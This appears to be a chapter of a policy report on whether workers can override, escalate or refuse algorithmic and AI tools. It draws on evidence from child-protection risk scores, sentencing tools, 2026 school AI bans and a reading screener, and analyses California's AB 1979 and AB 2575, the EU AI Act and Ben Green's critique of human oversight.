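The clearest evidence that refusing an AI tool would have meant losing a benefit comes from child protection. *Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills, describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers in the county decide each weekday morning which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. The software showed no score for the other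 families. The trial covered 4,681 children, and families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

The score was based almost entirely on records that workers could already look up, mainly the family's past contact with the agency. The model did not use the new allegation. Workers were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

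Grimon and Mills found in hospital records from across the state that children whose team had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. These children also did better, by 0.05 standard deviations, on an index of harm that included emergency visits, exposure to drugs and confirmed maltreatment. The index result is barely significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.046), and the injury result falls just short (p = 0.068). An earlier version of *Better Together?* put the fall in injury admissions higher, at 29 per cent.

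The current estimate is about 34 fewer injury admissions per 1,000 children reported, and its standard error gives a 95 per cent range from about 71 fewer to 3 more. A similar county that delayed such a tool by a year would therefore probably have allowed some avoidable injuries, but nobody could say with any confidence how many.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for the current allegation and recent changes at home. A manager who judged the tool by how closely workers followed the score would have concluded that it had failed.

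The trial also shows why overriding individual scores should be distinguished from vetoing the tool. Workers could disagree with any score and the children still benefited, whereas a veto would have prevented that benefit. Grimon and Mills estimate that decisions based on the score alone would probably have turned out worse than those of workers who had it, which is another reason not to assume that every override does harm.

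Some American states have held back such tools for fear that they would entrench racial bias. The smaller racial gap among low-risk children in the Colorado trial suggests otherwise. But only about 170 children in the trial were Black, so a county with a larger Black population would need its own evidence.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) also found a benefit. In a randomised trial covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, supervisors used a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score reduced later reports of maltreatment, with no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Unlike the Colorado teams, the supervisors acted directly on high scores, and more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care. Reports may have fallen partly because those children no longer lived with the family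 that people had been reporting. Removing a child is a grave step if the score is wrong, so this tool could do more harm than the one in Colorado.

### Judges who ignored a tool

Pennsylvania's criminal judges almost completely ignored a risk tool, and it is hard to find anything that anyone lost as a result. A 2010 law required the state to adopt such a tool for sentencing, and its use began in July 2020, according to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk assessment* page. The tool adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions. If the total suggests a low or high risk of another conviction, the words "Additional Information" appear on the judge's sentencing form. The judge is then supposed to consider ordering a report on the defendant's background, which might show that the defendant is a good candidate for an alternative to prison.

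For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's judges. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Several did not know where on the form to look for it, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that it existed. Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached took part, but those who did probably knew more about the tool than most. The commission's own figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

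Many of the judges wanted more data when sentencing, and some were enthusiastic about other risk tools, so their response to this one wasn't algorithm aversion, though it looks similar. They found the tool useless. It could help a defendant only if the words on the form persuaded a judge to order a report and the report then changed the sentence. Judges told Pruss that reports hardly ever changed sentences. In the biggest counties, the reports mostly contained things a judge could learn by talking to the defendant.

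Using the tool might even have done harm. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant may be facing only a short sentence. Suppose the tool had led judges to order 100 extra reports on people in jail, and 2 of the reports had changed a sentence. At 60 days per report, the other 98 people would have spent up to 5,880 extra days in jail with no change to their sentences. Probation officers, who prepare the reports, were also relieved that the expected surge in work never came.

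Pruss discloses having supported campaigns against such technology, and judges may not know what influences their sentences. Still, the commission's figures are consistent with the interviews. The main waste was the decade the state spent developing the tool.

Earlier objections may have done some harm. Critics had persuaded the commission to stop showing judges the risk scores themselves, and a tool that included the scores might have had more influence, for better or worse. Evidence from bail decisions suggests that ignoring a more direct recommendation can do a lot of harm. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that judges who often followed a pretrial tool's advice to release defendants released more than three times as many as judges who rarely followed it, and their defendants were no more likely to reoffend. If the two groups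 of judges had similar defendants, the judges who rarely followed the advice were jailing many people without making anyone safer.

### The school bans of September 2026

Schools have gone further than ignoring AI. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI, meaning software such as chatbots that produces text, images or other content. It runs from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) puts the number of pupils affected at nearly 600,000, two thirds of the total. Within hours, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, Los Angeles had barred AI from school devices for the 2026–27 school year. These are the two largest school districts in the country, as Klein (2026) notes in *New York, Los Angeles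 Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

MeriTalk SLG reports that New York's ban still lets teachers plan lessons with approved AI tools, but bars pupils of every age from using companion chatbots. Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, adds that teachers may not use AI for grading, and that pupils with disabilities and those learning English keep their assistive technology. This exception should reduce the harm from the ban, because these pupils may have the most to lose. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for both groups and warned against losing those benefits.

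Parents did most to bring about the New York moratorium. Haimson's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* launched a petition to the mayor and the schools chancellor on behalf of parents, educators and others. Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* describes parents and advocates, joined by some teachers, pupils and politicians, delivering a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall. They wanted the mayor to break with his chancellor. In June, Fordham (2026) reported that 29 members of the City Council had called for an immediate pause. PoliticsNY's *AI gets a timeout* (2026) also credits teachers with months of pressure, but Hidalgo (2026) writes in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* that parents' organising forced the decision.

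Their objections were mostly about learning. The protesters cited privacy, cognitive development, creativity and the environment, and the council members listed similar worries, along with basic skills and mental health. Errors played a smaller part. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* warns that generative AI can produce inaccurate or biased information and can help pupils bypass thinking they need to do themselves. These are general risks of the technology, and the notice does not tie them to a fault in any particular product. The moratorium is therefore more a precaution than a response to a known fault, and judging from pupils' later results whether it was wise will require a comparison group.

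It is less clear who drove the decision in Los Angeles. Axios quotes worried parents from a national campaign and mentions that the district had already cracked down on screen time, but it does not credit teachers with the decision or describe a tool that had failed.

Teachers share many of the parents' worries. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Axios cites, 55 per cent of teachers said that pupils mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57 per cent said that AI makes it harder to tell what pupils know. Shen (2026), in *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?*, found that teachers at a union workshop were hopeful about using AI to plan lessons but feared that it would undermine pupils' thinking. The union, the American Federation of Teachers, runs AI training with three technology companies, and its president has called for restrictions on tools aimed at pupils. Teachers' worry deserves attention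 because they see the shortcuts every day, but they cannot easily tell how the same pupils would have done without AI.

A broad ban also creates confusion about what it covers. Days before term, Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which tools were affected. Google's Gemini can appear when a pupil runs an ordinary search on a school laptop, so a school may remove a useful maths program while pupils can still reach the chatbot.

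### New Mexico's reading test

The dispute in New Mexico concerned a single product, Amira, which listens to children reading aloud and picks out their mistakes. It also tutors children and screens them for dyslexia. Since the 2025–26 school year, the state had required public schools to use it from kindergarten to second grade. *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* (Robbins, 2026) reports that the Santa Fe and Los Alamos school districts both stopped using Amira shortly before the new school year.

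Parents had raised concerns, and superintendents, who are senior managers, made the decisions. Parents feared that the company was keeping recordings of their children's voices to train commercial products. The Los Alamos superintendent wrote that families were asking where the recordings were stored and who could access them, and that she could not fully answer. Her district also wanted the state to resolve concerns about accuracy. Albuquerque, the state's largest district, kept using Amira.

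A privacy complaint can be justified even if the software assesses children perfectly. It may also have a less disruptive remedy than a pause, such as a contract requiring the company to delete the recordings and an outside check that it has. Doubts about accuracy, however, can be settled only by comparing Amira's results with a careful assessment of the same children.

Casap, a former Google executive and longtime advocate of classroom technology, argues in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that the backlash against AI will hurt children who struggle to read. His best evidence is a state report showing that the screener Amira flagged 16.7 per cent of first graders for signs of dyslexia, in line with national estimates, while the previous screener had flagged 45 per cent. Casap concludes that the old test wrongly labelled many children, often because English was not their first language.

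Casap is probably right that the old screener raised too many false alarms, but flagging fewer children does not show that Amira flags the right ones. Suppose 150 of 1,000 first graders have dyslexia. The old screener flags 450 children, including 140 of the 150, and Amira flags 167, including 100 of the 150. Amira cuts false alarms from 310 to 67 but misses 50 children with dyslexia instead of 10. Casap acknowledges that speech recognition can misjudge children with accents or speech differences, so those children could be wrongly flagged or missed.

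Albuquerque's reading results raise similar doubts. Its first and second graders recorded their highest scores since at least 2021 with Amira, but the state had switched to Amira from an earlier test, Istation. The higher scores could come from better reading, an easier test or both.

The two districts that paused Amira kept testing children. Los Alamos switched to DIBELS, a reading test that a teacher gives in person, and Santa Fe planned to use other software that makes no voice recordings. The harm from the pause therefore depends on how much worse the substitute is than Amira. It could be small if teachers have time to give the test properly, or large if the substitute misses children whom Amira would have found. Young readers can't easily make up a lost year, so the districts have good reason to find out. New Mexico has since let districts across the state opt out, so the state could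 compare districts that use Amira with those that don't by giving children in both the same independent reading test.

Casap complains that people now put reading screeners in the same category as ChatGPT. The New York moratorium, as written, avoids that mistake because its restrictions on pupils cover only generative AI.

### Mixed evidence on AI and learning

Researchers can test the worry that AI harms learning, and the results so far are mixed. According to Axios, some studies found that personalised AI tutors helped people learn, but others found weaker critical thinking among people who wrote essays with AI's help.

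Both findings can be true because they concern different uses. A pupil still does the thinking when a tutor makes them work through a problem, but skips much of it when a chatbot drafts their essay.

Whether New York's moratorium hurts pupils' learning depends on how they would have used AI this year. The pause means they learn less if they would mostly have worked with good AI tutors, but it protects them if they would mostly have had chatbots write their essays.

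Suppose a district has three AI tools, and a third of its pupils use each one. The first raises test scores by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. Another has no effect, and the last lowers scores by 0.45. The district's choice of policy then has these results:

| Policy | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Allow all three tools | −0.05 |
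| Pause all three | 0 |
| Keep only the one that works | +0.10 |

With these invented figures, pausing everything is slightly better than allowing everything, so the parents' caution would be reasonable if those were the only options. If the harmful tool lowered scores by only 0.15, allowing everything would be better, with an average gain of 0.05. In both cases, judging each tool separately is better than either policy, but it requires knowing which tools help and which do harm. A vendor's brochure or a teacher's impression of one class is poor evidence of that. The same tool may also help in one classroom and do nothing in another, so a district has to test how teachers will use the software as well as the software itself.

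A big city could easily run such a test. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs roughly 16/0.2², or 400, pupils in each group. Pupils in the same class resemble one another, so a trial that assigns whole classes needs more. With 25 pupils to a class and a typical correlation of 0.15 between classmates, it needs 4.6 times as many, or about 1,840 in each group. The total is about 3,700 pupils, or 0.6 per cent of those under New York's moratorium.

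The city is already piloting a few vetted AI tools in its high schools. The pilots will help it decide which to keep only if it also collects results from similar pupils who don't use them. Even then, the results will show little about how such tools affect seven-year-olds learning to read.

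## Legal rights to override or refuse AI

The social workers in the Colorado trial could disagree with any score without taking the tool away from everyone else. That makes an override cheaper for an employer to tolerate than a strike or a ban, and several recent laws and bills try to protect it. But a "right to override" can mean several things. Suppose the nurse on the invented ward dismisses the red banner and does not call the doctor. Four legal questions follow:

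1. Does the law let her dismiss it?
2. May the hospital punish her for doing so?
3. If the patient comes to harm, who has to pay, and would the answer differ if she had obeyed the banner?
4. Does anyone have to examine the software afterwards?

A law may settle only whether a frontline professional can dismiss an AI system's banner. Her manager can still mark her down for dismissing it, a court can blame her if she was wrong, and the banner will misfire again after the next physiotherapy session.

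California's legislature passed two bills on clinical AI in 2026, both backed by the state's main nurses' union. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575. Their final texts differ mainly on punishment and liability:

| | AB 1979 (signed) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| **May the practitioner override?** | Employers must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' judgment | Declares that care workers should be free to use their judgment |
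| **May the employer punish it?** | No rule | Not solely for overriding or relying on the system |
| **Who is liable?** | No rule | Developers and hospitals lose one defence |
| **Must anyone examine the system?** | No rule | No rule |

### What California signed

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. Nurses count as licensed providers. A sepsis score counts as clinical decision support because it helps providers decide on diagnosis or treatment, but software that books appointments does not.

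The law covers only AI, which California defines as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. A hospital might argue that a simple fixed rule, such as the Boston reminder to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, is not AI because it infers nothing. If courts agreed, the law would not cover much of the software that researchers have studied.

AB 1979 also bars employers from using AI to perform, on its own, any clinical function that legally requires a professional licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. These bans are firmer than the duty to preserve judgment, which requires "reasonable" steps that nobody has defined. A hospital could install a dismiss button, tell nurses they may press it, and claim to have complied. If the hospital also set a target like the one alleged at UnitedHealth, a court might decide that the nurses had no real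 ability to use their judgment, but the text leaves this unclear.

Enforcement is also patchy. The state's medical boards can act against a physician who breaks the law, and licensing boards can seek a court order against conduct that amounts to practising without a licence. But the duty to preserve judgment falls mostly on institutions, and the new section sets no fine for a hospital that neglects it and creates no way for an overruled nurse to complain.

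The union had wanted a stricter bill. In March, National Nurses United's *A.B. 1979* (2026) described a bill that would prohibit employers from using AI for any health care activity requiring a professional's clinical judgment. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version instead required employers to ensure that staff did not base clinical decisions solely on an AI system's output, and that a professional exercised independent judgment before approving any decision based on it. By July, lawmakers had changed the bill so that employers only had to take reasonable steps to ensure this, and the Medical Board took a neutral position.

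The April version would have required professionals to use their judgment, but the final law requires only that they be able to. People who have the power to override a system may rarely use it, and the Polish clerks almost never did. However, the stricter duty would have been very hard to check. If a doctor approved 40 recommendations in an hour, an inspector might suspect that the doctor read none of them closely, but the record of approvals couldn't confirm it.

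Hospitals objected that the bill's early wording would have blocked useful software. In a letter, the California Hospital Association called the wording a "virtual ban" and said it threatened tools that draft discharge instructions, shift-handover summaries and clinical notes. In May the association's lobbyist, Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, urged Assembly members to vote no unless the bill was amended, arguing that AI tools save lives and reduce clinicians' workload. Hospitals have a financial interest in the dispute, and nurses have an interest in protecting their jobs. Still, the complaint about drafting tools was reasonable. A nurse who corrects a drafted handover note is using her judgment, and banning the drafting tool would not have given her more freedom to use it.

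AB 1979 protects a clinician's judgment when software informs the care, but hospitals can still write protocols and senior clinicians can still overrule junior ones. The law therefore does not quite fit the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call", which the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) used to announce the health care measures.

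### The bill Newsom vetoed

The version of AB 2575 that both houses passed on 31 August, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), barred employers from retaliating against a worker giving direct patient care "based solely on the worker’s override of, or reliance on," a system's output. The worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws. The commissioner could investigate, order temporary relief, fine the employer or sue.

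The bill sensibly protected reliance on AI as well as overrides. If it had protected only overrides, a nurse unsure about an alert would have been legally safer dismissing it, even when she thought it was probably right.

The protection had limits. In May the Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, noted that workers would still have to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and exercise independent judgment. The final version also required them to follow their employer's written policies. A hospital could have defeated the protection by writing "nurses must follow sepsis alerts" into its handbook, so the drafters excluded any policy that requires workers to accept a system's output or forbids them to override it.

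A case like Adam Hart's shows how hard that line would have been to draw. Hart refused to start fluids that the hospital's protocol called for after a sepsis alert. In California, a hospital could plausibly have argued that its protocol was an ordinary treatment policy, which staff must follow. A nurse could plausibly have replied that a protocol triggered automatically by an alert amounts to a duty to defer to the alert.

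The word "solely" would also have made claims harder to win. Suppose a hospital dismissed a nurse who had overridden an alert and had also arrived late twice that month. To win, she would have had to show that the lateness was a pretext. If it was a real but minor reason for the dismissal, she might have lost even though the override was the main one.

The bill would not have covered many of the workers in earlier disputes. The insurance case managers in the UnitedHealth lawsuit and the 12 reviewers at Montefiore did not give direct patient care. Kaiser's advice-line nurses probably do, so the bill might have helped those who say they lose points for disagreeing with the software. It would not have covered the software that scores their empathy, because that software rates the nurse, not the patient's treatment. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser and has a hoarse voice,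 said she has struggled with the empathy scoring (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

Lawmakers had already removed the provisions for telling staff what a system does. The April version, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), required employers to give users information about each system, including a notice that workers may override it. The June text, in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026), replaced this with a right to ask for an inventory of the systems in use and a summary of each one's purpose, limits, testing and performance. It also deleted a list of the system's inputs. The final bill contained none of these provisions. That list would have been especially useful, because a nurse who knows the software has no data on exercise has good reason to distrust its banner after physiotherapy.

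In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill would have made the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The drafters had tried to prevent this by limiting the commissioner to deciding whether the employer had retaliated. Under the final text, the commissioner would not have had to rule on whether the worker had met clinical standards, and could not have bound a malpractice court or licensing board.

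The objection still has some force. Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert, the patient deteriorates, and the hospital fires her for negligence. Whether that reason looks believable or like an excuse depends on how good her care was, so the commissioner would find it hard to judge the hospital's motive without forming a view of the care.

But the commissioner could look for other evidence of the hospital's motive, such as whether it had fired nurses who made equally serious mistakes without overriding any software, or whether anyone had read the patient's chart before dismissing the nurse. Where the clinical question was unavoidable, the nursing board could have given an opinion. Newsom's complaint was therefore a better argument for amending the bill than for leaving nurses without the protection.

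Supporters also exaggerated what the bill did. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, said in a statement from National Nurses United (2026) that Californians want their nurse, not a robot, "making the final call", and that the bill achieved this. A union leader added that it ensured AI tools would not replace jobs. The final text neither gave nurses the last word over doctors or managers nor restricted layoffs.

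After the veto, the union said in a release carried by Targeted News Service that Newsom had given hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses who override unsafe artificial intelligence". This is an overstatement, because California already bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about unsafe care. But that law covers complaints, and a nurse who only dismisses a banner has not made one. Reporting the fault too would protect her better and be more useful to other wards.

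Two other laws that Newsom signed the same day fill small parts of the gap. According to the Governor of California's announcement, one stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss a worker. A hospital therefore cannot fire a nurse based solely on an AI tool's count of her overrides, although a manager who reads the count can still decide to fire her. The other, SB 503, requires developers and users of clinical tools to look for biased effects and reduce them, and Nonalgorithmic adds that users must keep monitoring for them. None of these laws requires a hospital to examine an alert because its nurses keep dismissing it.

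### Blame for not overriding

AB 2575 would also have changed the legal consequences when a practitioner follows bad advice from software. Suppose software wrongly rates a patient as stable, the nurse accepts the rating, and the patient dies. The family sues the developer, which may argue that the nurse should have noticed the mistake and that her failure was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between the original wrong and the harm. If the court agrees, the developer owes nothing, even if the software was defective.

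The bill would have barred that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, including hospitals. These defendants could still have argued that the nurse was partly to blame. In a simple system of shared fault, if the damages are $1 million and the jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the developer, 30 per cent to the hospital and 20 per cent to the nurse, the developer pays $500,000. With a successful superseding-cause defence, it pays nothing. California's rules for dividing damages are more complicated, but the difference between paying a reduced share and paying nothing remains.

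The veto's practical effect is unclear. American courts generally accept a superseding cause only if the later mistake was hard to foresee. Automation bias is well known, so a developer can easily foresee that a busy nurse will sometimes accept a wrong output. The defence should therefore often fail, but a family may have to pay lawyers for years before a court rules on it. California law already stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but a developer may still try to blame the nurse. According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom's message did not discuss the liability clause, so his view of it is unknown.

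The best-known account of why this matters is *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

Two of Elish's examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and made it worse. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft.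 The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that accounts focused on those mistakes tend to overlook the people who designed the panel or who left pilots to take over at a very difficult moment.

A few famous accidents can show how operators come to be blamed, but not how often they are. In the Robodebt case, by contrast, the Royal Commission mainly criticised ministers and senior officials, not the compliance officers who had carried out the scheme. But those findings took a public inquiry with the power to demand emails, and a family suing over one death on a hospital ward will not have such an inquiry.

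Elish's argument also applies to Newsom's decision to sign AB 1979 but not AB 2575. AB 1979 makes it easier to say that a clinician had the authority to reject a bad recommendation. AB 2575 would have limited how far a developer or hospital could use that authority in its own defence. Without that limit, the signed law could have the side effect of strengthening the case against a nurse who failed to override one.

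Blame also affects whether a worried nurse overrides the software. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, she expects one unit of blame, because she can point to the software. If she overrides it and it was right, she expects five. Her expected blame is therefore 0.7 units if she follows the software (0.7 × 1) and 1.5 if she overrides it (0.3 × 5). To protect herself, she will follow advice that she thinks is probably wrong, and will override it only if she is more than 83 per cent sure that it is wrong. If protection against retaliation reduced the five units to two, the threshold would fall to 67 per cent and she would override.

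If both mistakes would do equal harm, a threshold of 50 per cent best serves the patient. The law can also push the threshold too low. If nobody could ever criticise an override, a nurse who disliked the software would have no reason to reconsider before overriding it, and the bail judges show that this can lead to bad overrides. AB 2575 was therefore right to keep the standard of care in place.

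### The federal Right to Override Act

The Right to Override Act (S. 2997), introduced in the US Senate in 2025, covers both whether clinicians may override AI and what employers do with those overrides. It provides for feedback from people who use clinical AI, committees that include staff, and limits on sharing data about overrides. The committees and feedback would give nurses a way to raise objections, which neither California bill provides. But staff can be heard without the fault being fixed, as Colleen Taylor found at Centrelink.

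The limits on data protect staff, because an employer that can see who overrides what can turn the figures into a performance score, and staff who expect this will stop overriding. But hospitals need to pool their data to find faults that appear only a few times at each one. Sharing totals without names would mostly meet both needs, since the complaint thresholds described earlier depend only on how many people object. On a ward with four nurses, though, colleagues could probably guess who had objected.

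Congress has not passed the bill. If it does not do so before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse, though a senator could then reintroduce it.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on the company that builds a "high-risk" AI system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include software that marks pupils' work, helps decide who gets public benefits or ranks emergency patients by urgency, as well as many medical devices that contain AI.

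Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Unusually for a statute, the article specifically requires the design to help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since people can know about a bias and still show it.

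Article 26 requires an employer or agency that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, a requirement similar to a union's notice clause.

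The duty to suspend goes further than anything in the two California bills. Notes from thirty nurses that a banner misfires after physiotherapy could give a hospital reason to suspect a risk, and managers would then find it difficult to do nothing. The hospital could still decide that the problem was a nuisance rather than a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act is weaker on who gets to override. Article 26 gives authority to the overseers an employer picks, and a hospital might pick a specialist in an office who never meets the patient. The article would then give no power to the nurse at the bedside. Neither article bans retaliation for an override. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of it, but a nurse who dismisses a bad alert has not reported a violation.

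These duties have not yet taken effect, so nobody can judge their results. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A less well-known law, the Platform Work Directive, more directly protects the people who oversee automated decisions from punishment. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and taxi firms, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Article 10 requires these companies to have enough competent people to oversee their automated decisions, with authority to override them. Companies may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat those people for doing that job.

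The directive also requires companies to evaluate the automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the company must act, including by changing the system or ending its use if appropriate. The same article therefore covers override, protection and evaluation, but it protects the people who check the app's decisions, not the couriers who complain about them. The directive applies to labour platforms, so it does not cover an ordinary hospital or school, although it might cover an app that assigns temporary nurses to shifts.

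The EU has adopted a liability rule that resembles the vetoed part of AB 2575. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, that mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If defective software gave a wrong assessment of a patient and a nurse relied on it, the developer could not tell the family to recover part of the money from the nurse. The family would still have to show that the software was defective, and the developer might later be able to claim a contribution from the hospital under national law.

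### Ben Green's objection

All these laws assume that people can notice when a system is wrong. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff keep the discretion to depart from a system's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. The April version of AB 1979 combined the first and third approaches, while the law that Newsom signed relies mainly on staff discretion.

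Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often make the results worse when they intervene. Giving them explanations or more discretion does not reliably fix this. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they let officials use a flawed algorithm for serious decisions and defend it by pointing to the person overseeing it. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for errors, so the policies create the crumple zone that Elish describes.

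The second step depends on whether the promise of oversight changes which systems employers adopt. Suppose a system makes 1,000 harmful errors a year and staff catch 30 per cent of them. If the employer would have bought the system anyway, the right to override prevents 300 errors a year. But if the employer bought it only because it expected staff to catch 90 per cent, the promise of oversight led to the 700 errors that staff missed, minus any errors people would have made without the system.

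Some of the evidence supports Green. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, and the Polish clerks barely intervened. Other evidence fits his argument less well. Allegheny County's call workers investigated many of the families whose risk a faulty score had understated, and the Colorado social workers probably did better with a score than the score would have done alone. Both groups could consult information beyond the score. Green's claim is strongest where staff have little time and no information beyond what the system uses, and weakest where they can check the output against the person in front of them.

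As AI improves, people will find its remaining mistakes harder to spot, which supports Green's doubts. But AI will also make fewer mistakes, so relying on a weak check will do less damage on average.

Green wants machines supervised, but he proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

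That would have helped with Robodebt, where the method was unlawful from the start and the pilots had already shown that many people would not respond. It would help less with faults that appear after launch. Boston's amiodarone alert worked until somebody changed a drug code, which a review before launch could not have caught. Public approval also suits a welfare agency better than a private hospital that buys a new version of its record software every few months.

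Green's demand for evidence is easier to carry over to hospitals. A hospital could show nurses old cases, some with errors deliberately added to the software's advice, and count how many errors they caught and how often they rejected good advice. If they caught 3 errors in 10, the hospital would know not to buy a system whose safety depended on their catching 9. AB 1979 would let a hospital count such a test among its reasonable steps but would not require one.

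## How to design a right to escalate or stop a system

Even if a hospital tests its nurses before buying a system, some faults appear only later, like the one in Boston's amiodarone alert. Practitioners who notice such a fault need a way to act on it. An employer could give them a right to override one output and record why, escalate a concern and get an answer, stop the system while somebody reviews it, or veto the system outright.

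| Right | Who decides | How long it lasts | What it can catch | How people can misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override with a recorded reason | The practitioner | One case | An error about one patient, and repeated errors if someone reads the reasons | Staff dismiss good advice out of habit; managers penalise people who override |
| Escalation with a duty to reply | A reviewer | Until the reply, while the system keeps running | Faults that recur across patients | Staff send in unrelated grievances; the reviewer sends empty replies |
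| Temporary stop that triggers a review | A practitioner starts it and a reviewer ends it | Hours or days | Dangerous faults, before they harm more people | Staff use stops as leverage in a dispute; managers drag out the review or cut it short |
| Standing veto | A union or staff council | Until the holder lifts it | Systems that are unacceptable however well they perform | The holder blocks a good system to protect jobs, or trades consent for pay |

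If a red warning banner appears wrongly because a patient has just climbed the stairs, the nurse needs only the right to override it. If the banner misfires after most physiotherapy sessions, she also needs the right to escalate, because overriding each warning won't fix the system. The right to stop a system temporarily is for more serious cases, such as a dosing tool that seems to be confusing milligrams with micrograms. None of these rights helps much when a system fails without any visible sign.

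A duty to reply is worth little unless the reply has to address the complaint. The Centrelink help desk answered Colleen Taylor by repeating the policy she was objecting to. A useful reply would include what the reviewer checked, what they found and what will change.

The standing veto is the hardest to justify because it can continue without evidence, and while it lasts the system produces no results that could show the veto was a mistake. If staff had vetoed the Colorado risk score, some children would probably have suffered avoidable injuries. A standing veto makes most sense when no further data could change the answer, as with Robodebt's unlawful averaging, but a court or regulator is better placed than frontline staff to decide a question of law.

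### Aviation safety reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. A hospital that finds a fault in widely used software can similarly lack a way to warn other hospitals.

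The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots and suspend their licences. It set up a safety reporting programme in 1975 and then asked NASA, which has no such powers, to receive the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA could keep reporters anonymous, which would encourage more people to report.

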